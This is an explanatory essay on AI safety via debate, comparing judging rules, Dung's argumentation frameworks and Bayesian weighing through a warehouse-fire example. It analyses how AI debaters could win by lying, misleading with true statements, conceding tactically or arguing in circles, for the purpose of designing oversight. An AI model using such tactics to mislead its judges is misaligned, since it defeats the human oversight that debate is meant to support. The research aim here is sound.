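Demski then noticed that the safest way to avoid saying anything false is to say very little. In the long sum, the rules forced Alice to give a total for each half of the list. Without that requirement, she can claim only that the list totals 42. Bob says it totals 40, with 21 in the first half and 19 in the second. Alice replies that he is lying and refuses to say where. The judge cannot add up the whole list, so Bob cannot show that Alice's total is false, and he has given her three figures to attack. If the judge tends to trust whoever answered first, Alice wins with a false total.

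The judge could require debaters to support their claims when asked. This works for the sum because everyone knows that support there means two sub-totals that add up to the total. It is harder to say when Alice has given enough support for the claim that the burns point to the panel. If Bob can always ask for more, she has to keep making statements, any of which might contain an error that loses her the debate.

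The warehouse example also shows how a trivial mistake can decide the verdict. Suppose Alice mentions in passing that the alarm rang at 2.10 a.m., and Bob produces a log showing that it rang at 2.12. Nobody thinks the two-minute difference matters to the cause of the fire, but Alice has made the first false statement, so the judge must find that the heater started it.

The judge could ignore falsehoods that make no difference to the conclusion. The time of the alarm is an easy case, but others are harder. If Alice says that the panel failed its inspection six months before the fire when it was really nine, the error might matter a little, because somebody had more time to repair the panel. To decide which errors count, the judge has to know how strongly each statement supports the conclusion, which the rule doesn't specify.

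A debater may also make several mistakes before reaching an important truth. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, ran debates on programming, mathematics and visual puzzles in 2026. To save money, the researchers stopped the critic, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, from reasoning privately before it spoke. The critic often announced a few flaws, realised they were not flaws, and only then found a real one. The researchers note that the judge would be very suspicious of the critic by that point. A judge who ended the debate at the first mistaken criticism would never hear the correct one.

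### What a debater could have defended

Under Christiano's rule, the judge's trust depends on how many rounds of debate are left. If none are left, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have said. If N + 1 rounds are left and nobody challenges a statement, the judge assumes that the debater who made it could have defended it in a debate of N rounds.

This removes most of the advantage of speaking last. If Bob claims in his final turn that the electricity was off, the judge considers only how plausible the claim is on its own. If he makes the claim with four rounds left and Alice doesn't dispute it, the judge has some reason to believe it, because she had the time and a motive to attack it.

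Demski asked whether this was the school-debate rule again, and what would happen when somebody challenged a statement. Christiano referred him to the rules his team at OpenAI had used in 2019, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*. Under those recursive rules, the dispute over a challenged statement decided the whole debate. Christiano added that the team was already revising the rules so that the debaters would return to the original question after the dispute, and a debater who had made an untenable claim would receive a penalty.

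Under the 2019 rule, Alice wins the whole warehouse debate if she shows that the worker smelled paint and not kerosene, even though the heater might still have started the fire. The revision would instead penalize Bob for his false claim and let the judge consider the other evidence.

Demski also doubted that debaters would have any reason to justify their claims, or to do so honestly. Christiano answered that a debater who justifies a claim wins if the opponent neither justifies its own claim nor challenges the justification. A dishonest justification might succeed early in training, but the opponent would eventually learn to challenge it. This answers Demski's objection that debaters can win by saying very little. The answer is weaker for early training, and Christiano accepted that the judge's assumption would not be valid then, because a poor debater leaves many bad statements unchallenged.

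Even after training, an unchallenged statement may be false. Christiano pointed out that silence shows only that neither debater expects to gain much by arguing about the statement. *Writeup* describes a related problem with conceded objections. Its judges were told to assume that these were probably sound, but Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that this was wrong, because debaters concede for tactical reasons.

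Suppose, for example, that Alice is honest and has a 90% chance of winning. Bob raises an objection that he would win only 20% of the time if they debated it. The winner of that smaller debate wins the whole debate, so contesting the objection would reduce Alice's chance to 80%. If conceding it reduces her chance only to 85%, she will concede, and the judge will wrongly take a bad objection for a good one.

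The hardest question is what a judge can infer about the truth when two rival answers both survive a debate of N rounds. Christiano described this as basically the open research question. He hoped the inference would grow stronger as N increased, since a false answer should be harder to defend in a long debate than in a short one. In the meantime, his team told judges to assume that both answers were reasonable. A debater whose arguments were simple enough to settle in the time available usually beat one whose arguments left the opposite conclusion looking just as reasonable.

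In the warehouse debate, both answers are defensible. Even if the heater started the fire, extra rounds will not make it harder to defend the claim that the panel did, unless somebody finds new evidence. Christiano expected judges to ignore a statement when a conflicting one was equally defensible, which would leave this judge with little more than a guess.

Demski also worried that a debater could argue in a circle too large for the debate to expose. Alice might say that the panel overheated because its wiring was worn, that the wiring was worn because the panel had been carrying too much current, and that it must have been carrying too much current because it overheated. If the debate ends before Bob traces the reasons back to the start, the judge may never notice that the argument is circular.

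Christiano replied that the judge should not accept the last reason just because the debate has run out of rounds. At that point, "X because of Y and Z" should convince the judge only if Y, Z and the step from them to X are evident without further argument. Otherwise, "I don't know but I suspect X" is a better answer than "definitely X". Alice's circular argument therefore does not help her, because the judge has no independent reason to think that the panel was carrying too much current. That leaves the claim that its wiring was worn uncertain, and so also the claim that it overheated.

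The same caution applies to honest arguments that run out of time. It is also hard to apply, because the judge has to estimate how uncertain the last claim is and carry that uncertainty back through every earlier step. Christiano thought that writing precise instructions was not the main obstacle at the time, since good debaters would choose justifications that fit within the time left.

### Assuming that one debater is honest

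In the 2019 experiments, Barnes and colleagues also told judges to assume that at least one debater never lied or misled. Two people debated physics problems that the judge did not know how to solve, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a wrong one.

Assuming at least one debater is honest, a debater loses if there is compelling evidence that they lied or misled the judge, because the other debater must be the honest one. The judge can also accept any claim both debaters agree on, since an honest debater would not agree to a false one.

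The researchers thought that detecting a lie could be much easier than deciding which of two cases is stronger. A layperson may not know which of two long explanations of the ice cube is better, but may notice that one debater has given incompatible answers to a simple question. Full cases also become harder to compare as the subject gets more difficult, while a small claim stays small. The researchers therefore expected judging small claims to work better in fields the judge doesn't understand.

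Ambiguous language makes lies harder to catch. Suppose Alice says that the panel was faulty. This is true if she means that it had a missing label, but it helps her case only if she means that the wiring was dangerous, which is false. She can wait to see what Bob attacks and then choose the convenient meaning. Barnes and colleagues saw this tactic in a debate about an iceberg, where one debater used "the iceberg" to mean sometimes the ice alone and sometimes the ice and the air inside it.

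Their remedy was to let a debater cross-examine an earlier copy of the opponent. Bob can put his question to a copy of Alice saved just after she made the claim, before she knew what he would attack. If the copy says that "faulty" refers to the label, Bob attacks the step from the label to the fire. If it says the wiring, he produces the inspection report. If the answers vary, he shows the judge the contradiction. Human debaters can't be copied, so the researchers suggested teams of two, with one member staying out of the room until needed for questioning.

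The judge's assumption is false when both debaters lie. The researchers argued that this does not affect the equilibrium, provided the judge picks an honest debater over any kind of liar more than half the time. Suppose an honest debater wins 60% of debates against any liar, and two honest debaters each win half. If both are lying, at least one of them wins half the time or less and could win 60% by becoming honest. If only one is lying, that debater wins 40% and could win 50% by becoming honest. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to be honest, however the judge chooses between two liars.

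This reasoning applies when debaters can choose which answer to defend. It also doesn't show that judges prefer honesty to every kind of dishonesty. They may not when reasons support a conclusion without proving it, because a debater can then mislead without contradicting himself or getting a fact wrong. In the warehouse example, suppose Bob has seen all the evidence and privately thinks that the panel started the fire. He can still argue for the heater by mentioning only the kerosene, and everything he says about the evidence will be true. He is being dishonest because he is defending a conclusion he doesn't believe, but cross-examination won't expose this if he gives the same answer every time.

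Barnes and colleagues had a different worry, that early training may not reward gradual improvement. If the judge reliably rewards only complete honesty, a debater that lies five times may do no better than one that lies ten times. One reader of *Writeup* replied that the more frequent liar would usually be caught first. For example, suppose Alice and Bob take turns making statements, Alice starts, and the first to be caught lying loses. If Alice tells a catchable lie in one statement out of ten and Bob in one out of five, Alice wins about 64% of the time.

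The reader added that this depends on how judges treat corrections of irrelevant points, because a debater in trouble will argue that the point doesn't matter. An honest person can misremember two minutes, so the mistake about the alarm is less dangerous under this rule than under the rule that the first falsehood loses. But the judge now has to tell an innocent mistake from a lie.

If Alice and Bob are both honest, the assumption helps even less, because there is no lie to detect. The judge again has to weigh the strength of the two cases, which the researchers had hoped to avoid.

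### From true claims to better answers

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had changed the rules so that debaters proposed rival answers to a question and the judge decided which was better. In earlier debates, the judge had decided whether a claim was true, but Barnes and Christiano found truth too ambiguous a test. Their example is "The King of France is bald". France has no king, so calling the claim true seems wrong, but calling it false suggests that the king has hair.

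Having the judge compare answers helps when neither simple answer is quite right. Suppose a spark from the panel lit kerosene that had leaked from the heater. Whether "the panel started the fire" is true depends on what "started" means, and two debaters could argue about that word for a long time. A judge comparing answers can instead prefer "a spark from the panel lit kerosene from the heater" to either "the panel" or "the heater", because the owner learns from it that both need repair.

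A judge can also prefer a cautious answer to an overconfident one. "The panel is the more likely cause, but the heater has not been ruled out" may be better than "the panel caused the fire", even if the panel did cause it. Barnes and Christiano went further and scored the probabilities that debaters stated.

They also let the debaters dispute, in each round, which overall answer is better given the answers so far. This change was meant to deal with arguments whose individual claims are true but misleading. Previously, recursion forced an honest debater to attack one of the opponent's true claims. Now Bob can accept that the panel failed its inspection but argue that a missing label is no reason to blame the panel. Debaters can therefore use an undercutting defeater even when every premise is true.

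People can still disagree about which answer is "better", because accuracy, informativeness and usefulness can conflict. "Either the panel or the heater" is more likely to be correct than "the panel", but it is less useful to an owner who can afford only one repair. The new question focuses the debate on whether the burns count for more than the kerosene, but the judge still needs a way to decide this.

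The table compares the five winning rules. In the last column, the debaters have only the original three facts, except where noted.

| Winning rule | Is honesty the equilibrium? | Is there a useful signal earlier in training? | Can people follow it? | Verdict on the fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for the side that seems right | Not if the judge trusts the first answer too much; assigned sides remove that problem but oblige one debater to defend a wrong answer | Weak, because good arguments that fail to change the judge's mind earn nothing | Yes, though judges may stop checking once answers are usually right | Whatever the judge thinks |
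| An unanswered statement stands | No, unless other rules stop the last speaker from lying | Yes for answering points, but it also rewards making too many to answer | Yes, by keeping a list of points and replies | The heater, if Bob speaks last and says the electricity was off |
| The first falsehood loses | No, because a debater can win by saying little | Some, because debaters gain by putting off their first lie | Yes for plain facts, but not for disputed ones | The heater, if Alice gets the time of the alarm wrong |
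| Treat an unchallenged statement as one its author could defend in the rounds left | Possibly, if long debates make false answers hard to defend | Weak, because poor debaters miss bad statements | With difficulty, because the judge must keep track of uncertainty | Little more than a guess, because both answers are defensible |
| Assume that one debater is wholly honest | Yes, if judges prefer honesty to every kind of lie more than half the time | Uncertain, because a smaller number of lies may earn no reward | Yes, if they can tell lies from mistakes | None from the rule itself if both debaters are honest |

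## Accepting an argument until it is answered

School debate accepts a statement if nobody answers it, which favors whoever speaks last. A stricter standard accepts an argument only if every objection to it has a good answer. An answer is good only if every objection to it has a good answer too.

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung turned this idea into mathematics in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). Dung starts from the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best" and imagines two people whose countries are at war. The first says their governments cannot negotiate because the second person's government does not recognise the first's. The second replies that the first's government does not recognise the second's either. Neither can now claim victory without damaging their own position. Then the first adds that the second's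 government is a terrorist one, which would excuse refusing to recognise it. If the exchange stops there, the first person wins.

### Dung's framework

A framework in Dung's sense has two parts, a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. It leaves out everything else about them, so rebutting and undercutting defeaters both count simply as attacks. Here are four arguments about the warehouse fire:

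- **Burns** (Alice): The fire started at the panel, because the deepest burns are there.
- **Smell** (Bob): The fire started at the heater, because a worker smelled kerosene at the dock.
- **Spill** (Bob): Kerosene leaked from the heater and ran across the floor to the panel, so the burns would be deepest there wherever the fire started.
- **Electric** (Alice): The heater is electric and holds no kerosene.

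Burns and Smell attack each other because their conclusions conflict. Spill attacks Burns. Electric attacks Smell and Spill, because both depend on the heater burning kerosene. Nothing attacks Electric.

A set of arguments defends an argument if some member of the set attacks each of its attackers. To find the grounded set, the judge starts with no arguments, adds every argument that the current set defends, and repeats this until nothing changes:

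1. The empty set attacks nothing, so it defends only arguments that have no attackers. Electric is the only one, and the set becomes {Electric}.
2. Electric attacks both of the arguments that attack Burns, so the set now defends Burns. It does not defend Smell or Spill, because nothing in it attacks Electric. The set becomes {Electric, Burns}.
3. Another round adds nothing, so the judge stops.

The judge accepts Burns and finds that the fire started at the panel. Alice didn't need new evidence against the panel, because Electric removed both objections to the evidence she had.

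The result depends on which arguments are in the set. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) notes that Dung's framework assumes a fixed set of arguments, while people in a real debate keep producing new ones. Suppose Bob discovers that Alice's photograph of the electric heater shows a replacement that the owner bought after the fire. This new argument attacks Electric, and nothing attacks it. The judge then accepts the new argument in the first round, Spill in the second and Smell in the third, which reverses the verdict.

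In an introduction to the framework, Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, therefore describes argumentation as a matter of consistency, not truth. If Bob never investigates the photograph, Alice's case remains just as consistent, even though its main reply is false.

Modgil, in *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, describes how to apply the same standard to a dialogue. A statement wins if every attacking reply to it loses. The judge marks the last replies as winning and works back to the opening claim. Asking why a claim is true also counts as an attack, so whoever made the claim has to give a reason. Modgil hopes that people and AI systems can use such dialogues to reason together about ethical questions. But the verdict is sure to match Dung's only if the debaters make every permitted argument they could build from what has been said, so a debater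 who overlooks a good reply can lose a case that the standard would have accepted.

### When two arguments attack each other

Without Spill and Electric, only Burns and Smell are left, and they attack each other. Both have an attacker, so the first round adds nothing and the grounded set is empty. Dung calls this cautious reading "sceptical".

He also defines a more permissive reading, called credulous, based on the largest sets of arguments that contain no attacks among their members and defend every member. Burns and Smell each defend themselves by attacking the other, so the judge can accept either one, but not both. Dung's own example is Richard Nixon, who was presumably not a pacifist because he was a Republican, but presumably was one because he was a Quaker.

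In the fire debate, a sceptical judge names no winner, so the debaters learn nothing from the debate. A credulous judge finds both answers defensible and can only choose between them arbitrarily. The two readings differ more in a safety check. Suppose the arguments for and against letting an AI system delete some files attack each other. A sceptical judge doesn't accept that the deletion is safe, and so blocks it, but a credulous judge allows it because they ask only for a defensible case.

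Some systems allow for the sceptical result. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), a language model rules that either the challenge is valid, the rebuttal to it is valid, or the exchange is unresolved.

Rival positions can also share a conclusion. In Dstl's example, the grass is wet either because it is raining or because the sprinkler is on. Someone who only wants to know whether to wear boots can accept that the grass is wet without deciding why. Similarly, an insurer may only need to know that equipment in the warehouse started the fire, which Alice and Bob both believe.

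### Demski's two premises

Dung's framework takes the attacks as given, but in AI debate somebody has to find the objections, and the judge has to recognise which ones work. Demski's post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* argues that training could achieve this if two premises hold.

The first premise is that if a proposal is bad enough, there is an explanation of why it is bad that a person could understand. It comes from Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, who worried about using human approval to choose among a huge number of options. Even a perfect model of a person's judgement would make mistakes, so the option it rated highest might be terrible. Armstrong hypothesised that somebody could always explain to the person what was wrong with it. Demski is not certain of this but finds it plausible, because it is hard to see how an outcome could violate our values if nobody could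 ever explain the violation to us.

If people had a trustworthy source of these explanations, they could reject the terrible options. But an AI system trained only to argue against proposals would also learn to produce clever objections to good ones. Demski therefore adds a second premise, that every bad objection also has an explanation of why it is bad. The same holds for a bad reply to an objection, and so on. A second debater can then expose a bad objection, if the rewards give it a reason to.

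A reader of the post pointed out that describing a flaw may not be enough, because the judge must also see that the description is correct. A judge can understand the claim that falling debris caused the deep burns without being able to tell whether it did. The first premise also protects people only if they ask a broad enough question. Another reader noted that if the question is how much a policy would improve one statistic, the debaters may have no reason to mention the harm it would do elsewhere.

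Demski does not assume that the judge is reliable. In his example, a person choosing a delivery route approves any route the AI system calls "peaceful" without checking its length. The argument requires only that the person can correct this mistake once somebody explains it well enough. A third reader doubted that explanations would always be manageable, because showing why a misleading argument fails often takes longer than making it.

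### Rewards for each reply

In the game Demski proposes, one debater opens with a proposal and the two then take turns. The debate ends when neither has more to say, or at random after any turn. The judge rates each new reply as if nobody will answer it. If a reply seems to decisively defeat the previous argument, the debater who made it earns 1 point and the other loses 2. Conceding or giving an unconvincing reply earns nothing.

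In Demski's example, a person has found a $100 bill. The first AI system suggests buying a kitten. The second replies that the person may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking doughnuts to work instead. The judge is convinced, so the first system loses 2 points and the second gains 1. The first then says that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat doughnuts. This convinces the judge too, and the second system concedes. Both finish on −1. If the second had conceded at the start, both would have finished on 0.

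The points accumulate, so a debater who has lied once gains nothing by defending the lie. Suppose a debater has no honest reply left. Conceding is worth 0. A convincing lie earns 1 point but costs 2 if the opponent exposes it. Let *p* be the chance that the debate ends before the opponent can answer, and suppose that an opponent who gets a turn always exposes the lie. The lie is then worth, on average,

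1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

which is negative if *p* is less than one half. If a defeat cost only 1 point, the lie would be worth 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p*. Any chance of having the last word would then make lying better than conceding, which is why Demski makes a defeat cost 2.

Real opponents sometimes miss lies or fail to convince the judge. Let *t* be the chance that a true reply to a lie convinces the judge, and *f* the chance that a false reply to a true statement does. If we ignore the chance of the debate ending and look only one turn ahead, exposing a lie is worth *t* − 2*f*, because the liar may answer with another lie. Attacking a true statement with a lie is worth *f* − 2*t*. If *t* is more than twice *f*, debaters do better by exposing lies and leaving true statements alone. Demski concludes, roughly, that lying must be more than twice as hard as telling the truth.

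Suppose true replies convince the judge 80% of the time and false ones 30%. Exposing a lie is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, and attacking the truth is worth 0.3 − 1.6 = −1.3. If false replies convinced the judge 50% of the time, exposing a lie would be worth 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, so an honest debater would rather concede. Debaters could then lie with little risk because nobody would answer them, even though true replies would still convince the judge more often than false ones.

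These are averages, but some lies are much easier to tell than others. A general guarantee would require even the easiest lie to be twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest true refutation. Demski accepts that lying may still be a good strategy in some cases.

### Replies that only look decisive

Demski assumes that bad arguments have good answers, but good arguments may also have bad answers that look just as convincing. Even if every argument has a reply that seems decisive, honesty can be an equilibrium. A debater who expects an honest opponent prefers a true reply, because the opponent will concede to it and would attack a false one. But against an opponent who may lie, a true statement may be no safer than a false one, and the game can settle into other equilibria.

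Demski compares this situation to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by hurting the other, although both would do better by cooperating. A debater can gain 1 point by making the opponent lose 2. Unlike players in the usual version, a debater can leave at any time, and has good reason to leave early if they distrust the opponent.

This makes a healthy debate hard to recognise. An immediate concession can come from an honest debater who has no objection to a good proposal, or from one who has been deterred from objecting to a bad one. Short debates also give the system little practice at exposing dishonest objections.

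The game has some compensating advantages. Each reward depends only on a statement and the reply to it, so developers can train debaters to answer the current point without planning many turns ahead. Both debaters can also be honest, so if developers had a tool that detected deliberate lying from a model's internals, they could penalise lying in both. In a debate where one side must defend a wrong answer, the same penalty might prevent that side from learning to argue at all.

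### Shah's objections

Factored cognition is the idea that people can answer hard questions by breaking them into smaller ones, as Alice and Bob did with the long sum. Demski wanted to argue for debate without relying on this idea, but the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suspected that Demski's premises already implied a version of it.

In the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Shah distinguishes a strong and a weak version of factored cognition. In the strong version, a person can answer any question either directly or by choosing sub-questions and combining the answers. In the weak version, every question with a correct answer has a tree of sub-questions that a person could check step by step, even if they could never have found the tree. Debate needs only the weak version, because the debaters can find the tree.

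Shah tried to build such a tree from Demski's premises. To check an answer, the judge asks for the best objection and then for the best reply to that objection. If bad objections always have good replies, the judge can follow the exchange until no objection is left. The judge has to trust that the debaters have named the best objections, but Shah argued that they would do so in equilibrium.

Demski replied that a correct answer may have no convincing argument behind it. Suppose Plato ate fish two days before he met Socrates, and no evidence of the meal survives. If someone asks what he ate that day, "fish" is the correct answer, but no chain of objections and replies will establish it. Shah agreed that debate would not produce this answer, and said the honest answer would be that nobody can know. He had been treating an honest answer as one whose supporting arguments eventually leave no defeaters.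 In the end, he conceded that Demski's premises don't seem to imply weak factored cognition.

Shah also objected that the unusual scoring may be unnecessary. Demski thought that under zero-sum scoring, where one debater's gain is the other's loss, a losing debater would keep inventing replies to try to get the last word. Vojtěch Kovařík, whose analysis of debate was otherwise similar, had concluded that rewards should be zero-sum. Shah argued that if liars eventually run out of convincing replies and the debate is long enough, the honest debater gets the last word, so zero-sum scoring already rewards honesty. If liars never run out, nothing in the game distinguishes honest statements from dishonest ones, so no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium.

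Demski's scoring could even make matters worse. The first debater could open with a lie, and the second might concede rather than risk 2 points on a true reply that another lie could defeat. Demski agreed that this was "really bad". Even if the true reply is certain to convince the judge at first, it is worth making only if the chance that another lie will defeat it is below 50%.

Demski later edited the post to say that he had not given much of an argument for scoring that isn't zero-sum. Shah wanted to assume that convincing dishonest replies sometimes don't exist. Demski preferred the weaker assumption that they are harder to find during training, since he thought a clever enough opponent might find a persuasive reply to anything. But he recognised that this assumption also weakens the case for his scoring, because liars cannot keep arguing forever if lies are hard to find. The exchange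 left him somewhat less confident in debate, because it is difficult to be sure how hard lying will be for a system.

Demski's main idea survives these concessions. If people can always recognise a bad argument once somebody explains it, debate might prevent manipulation even on questions that nobody can break into checkable parts. Shah added a second condition, that some good arguments must have no convincing reply. Dung's framework shows why this is needed. The grounded set begins with arguments that nothing attacks, so if every argument has an attacker, the set stays empty however long the debate runs.

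### Attacks that come in degrees

Demski told Shah that his argument is easiest to understand if counterarguments either work or don't. That assumption fits a false claim about an electric heater better than the original facts of the fire. Suppose Alice opens with the burns and Bob replies with the smell of kerosene. If the judge doesn't find the smell decisive, Bob earns nothing and Alice's answer stands. But if Bob had opened with the smell and Alice had replied with the burns, the same judge might well have let Bob's answer stand.

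Dung's framework has the same limitation. If Alice adds the failed inspection and Bob doesn't know about the missing label, she has two reasons against his one. The inspection and the smell attack each other, just as the burns and the smell do, so the grounded set is still empty, and it would stay empty if she added ten more reasons for the panel. The framework also counts Spill as a full attack on Burns, even if Bob has only imagined that kerosene might have run across the floor.

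One remedy is to let the judge rank the arguments. In the versions Modgil describes, an attack fails if the judge strictly prefers the argument under attack. A judge who thinks the burns are stronger evidence than the smell can ignore Smell's attack, accept Burns and name Alice the winner. However, a ranking doesn't show how much stronger one argument is than another. If the smell ranks above both the burns and the inspection, it defeats each of them, even when the two together should outweigh it.

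*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) tested a ranking of this kind on fact-checking. An AI model scored the credibility of each piece of evidence, and when two pieces contradicted each other, the more credible one attacked the other. In all six settings tested, a language model was more accurate when the grounded set was used to filter the evidence than when it read the evidence directly. On one of the three collections of questions, though, the paper's method worked better without the filter. If two contradictory pieces are equally credible, neither attacks the other, so this version can accept both where Dung's sceptical reading would accept neither.

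A second remedy gives each attack a weight. *ConArg* (2012), which describes a program for solving such frameworks, uses an "inconsistency budget", the total weight of attacks the judge is willing to ignore. Suppose the burns' attack on the smell has a weight of 3 and the smell's attack on the burns has a weight of 2. With a budget of 2, the judge can ignore the attack on the burns and accept them, but cannot ignore the attack on the smell. With a budget of 3, either argument becomes acceptable again, so somebody has to justify the budget as well as the weights. The calculation can also be slow, because checking whether some choice of ignored attacks would make an argument acceptable is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a fast method that works for every large framework.

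A third remedy gives the arguments themselves strengths between 0 and 1, and lets support raise a strength as well as attack lower it. Han and colleagues use a formula called DF-QuAD. Subtract the strength of each attacker from 1 and multiply the results to get *A*. Do the same with the supporters to get *S*. If a claim starts with strength *b*, and *g* = *A* − *S*, then its final strength is

- *b* + (1 − *b*)*g* if *g* is positive or zero
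- *b* + *bg* if *g* is negative.

The claim that the panel started the fire begins at 0.5. The judge gives the burns a strength of 0.6, the failed inspection 0.3 and the smell 0.5. Then *S* = 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, *A* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.22, so the claim ends at 0.61. If Bob proves that the inspection failed only because of a missing label, his attack has strength 1 and reduces the inspection's strength to 0. The claim then falls to 0.55, so Alice loses one reason without losing the debate, a result that Dung's original version could not give.

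The result depends heavily on the judge's initial numbers. If the judge gives the burns 0.4 instead of 0.6, the claim ends at 0.45 and Bob wins. The formula combines the judge's estimates consistently, but it can't show whether 0.6 or 0.4 is the right estimate for the burns.

Researchers often ask a language model to estimate the arguments' starting strengths. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, extract the arguments from the text of a debate, give each an initial strength based on its plausibility in context, and then calculate the effects of attack and support. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, instead started every argument at 0.5 and compared a related formula's ranking of the arguments with the rankings of four language models from 2024. The models were given only the text, without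 a list of attacks. With the best instructions, the average correlation was 0.46 on short debates and 0.35 on the jury's arguments in the play *Twelve Angry Men*, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the models judged badly, because the formula used equal starting strengths and so ignored the quality of each argument, and a model that ranked a vague argument low for being vague would have agreed with it less.

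Han and colleagues also tested strengths on six collections of debates and discussions, including arguments before the US Supreme Court. Their method predicted 78.4% of the outcomes, against 74.4% for a language model that only read the debate. An earlier method that also used weighted arguments predicted about 65%, so adding a formula doesn't guarantee better verdicts. Part of the new method's success came from starting each claim at an AI model's estimate of how likely it was to be right, since accuracy fell when the researchers started every claim at 0.5. Because audiences, courts and other people decided the outcomes, predicting them shows that the strengths track what persuades people, which may not be what supports a true conclusion.

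## Weighing many considerations together

Formulas for weighted attacks leave open where the weights come from and why they should combine in a particular way. Irving and colleagues faced an earlier form of this problem in 2018. A debate stays short by following one line of argument, but many judgements draw on several lines of evidence.

Their remedy is to have one debater summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. The debate then narrows until it reaches a single consideration. They were confident this would work only when considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition.

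One line of argument can raise more than one consideration. In an interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes described a version of the vacation debate in which one debater points out that an expedited passport costs less than the more expensive flight to the rival destination. The judge has heard about passports, fees and air fares, but still has to decide how they combine.

In the warehouse case, Alice's summary might be "The burns and the failed inspection outweigh the smell of kerosene, so the fire started at the panel." Bob gains nothing by challenging the burns or the inspection, because both are real. If he challenges the claim that they outweigh the smell, the judge still has to answer the original question.

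The 2018 rules also let a debater win by showing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, even if the others survive. This suits a proof, but it would defeat any case built from several pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. If Alice calls the failed inspection slight evidence, Bob cannot beat her by showing that it is slight. The researchers wanted experiments before anyone relied on such debates, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

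### Likelihood ratios

In probability theory, the strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. Suppose the deepest burns are near the panel in 60% of fires that start at a panel, but in only 20% of fires that start at a heater. If those are the only two possible causes, finding the deepest burns near the panel has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the panel.

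Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the way to combine such ratios. The judge starts with the odds before hearing the evidence and multiplies them by the ratio for each fact. Suppose that the panel and the heater were equally likely at first, so the odds are 1, and that the three facts have these ratios:

- The deep burns near the panel: 3
- The failed inspection: 2
- The smell of kerosene: 1/4, because it is four times as probable if the fire started at the heater

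The new odds are 1 × 3 × 2 × 1/4 = 1.5, so the probability that the panel started the fire is 1.5 divided by 2.5, or 0.60. This calculation doesn't settle whether 60% is enough to name the panel as the cause.

Suppose Bob now reveals that the panel failed its inspection because of a missing label. The inspection's ratio falls from 2 to 1, which lowers the odds to 0.75 and the probability to 0.43, so the heater becomes the more likely cause. If the inspector had instead found a loose wire that an electrician later tightened, the ratio might fall only to 1.2, which gives a probability of 0.47. A rebutting defeater instead adds a new ratio and leaves the existing ones unchanged.

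The psychologists Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, developed a theory of argument strength on this basis. In *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies* (2006), they matched three traditional fallacies with widely accepted arguments of the same structure. The three were the argument from ignorance (that something is so because nobody has shown otherwise), the circular argument and the slippery slope. They concluded that the bad examples are weak because of their content, not their form.

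"Nobody has found a fault in the heater, so it has none" is an argument from ignorance. If engineers took the heater apart, in an inspection that misses only 5% of faults, they are 20 times as likely to find nothing if the heater is sound as if it is faulty. If a caretaker glanced at it, and a glance misses 90% of faults, the ratio is only about 1.1. Someone checking arguments against a list of fallacies would reject the argument in both cases, even though the engineers' inspection is strong evidence that the heater is sound and the caretaker's glance is almost none.

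Likelihood ratios also apply to logical arguments. *Capturing Argument in Agent-Based Models* points out that conditional probabilities can represent many kinds of relevance, including logical relations. For example, if a fact could not occur unless the conclusion were true, its ratio is infinite and the conclusion becomes certain. In *A normative theory of argument strength* (2006), Hahn and Oaksford argue that such a theory can justify finding one argument more convincing than another on grounds other than taste.

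The judge can take logarithms and add them instead of multiplying. In base 2, the burns contribute about 1.6, the inspection 1 and the smell −2, for a total of about 0.6 in favour of the panel. Addition is the kind of simple operation that the 2018 remedy requires. Alice can state a total and its parts, and Bob can dispute one part, as he did with the long sum.

Unlike the sub-totals in that sum, these strengths add up to the right total only if the facts are independent given the cause. This means that if you already knew where the fire started, learning one of the facts would not change the probability of the others.

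The figure of 0.60 also depends on having only two possible causes. If a cigarette were a third, half as likely as the heater after all the evidence, the panel would still be 1.5 times as likely as the heater, but the panel's probability would fall to 1.5 / (1.5 + 1 + 0.5), or 0.50.

### Facts that share a cause

Suppose Alice adds a fourth fact, that a roof beam above the panel collapsed. Beams collapse and the deepest burns appear where a fire burns hottest. If the hottest part of the fire is near the panel in 60% of panel fires and 20% of heater fires, the collapsed beam also has a ratio of 3.

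A judge who multiplies all four ratios gets odds of 4.5 and a probability of 0.82. But the beam and the burns have the same cause, the heat near the panel. If each appears exactly when the fire is hottest there, both appear in 60% of panel fires and 20% of heater fires, and their joint ratio is 3, not 9. The beam adds nothing once the judge knows about the burns, so Alice has counted one fact twice, although everything she said is true. The probability should stay at 0.60.

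When two facts depend on each other, they can also be stronger evidence together than the product of their separate strengths. The fact that the murderer was strong does little to clear George until the judge also learns that George is weak. Linked premises generally work this way, so a judge who rates each one alone will underrate the argument.

Barnes and Christiano deal with dependence by changing the questions. When a debater asks several questions in support of an argument, both sides must answer each one assuming that the debater's own answers to the earlier ones are correct. The judge would then ask how probable the collapsed beam is in each kind of fire, given deep burns near the panel. An honest debater would answer that it is equally probable in both, so the beam's ratio is 1.

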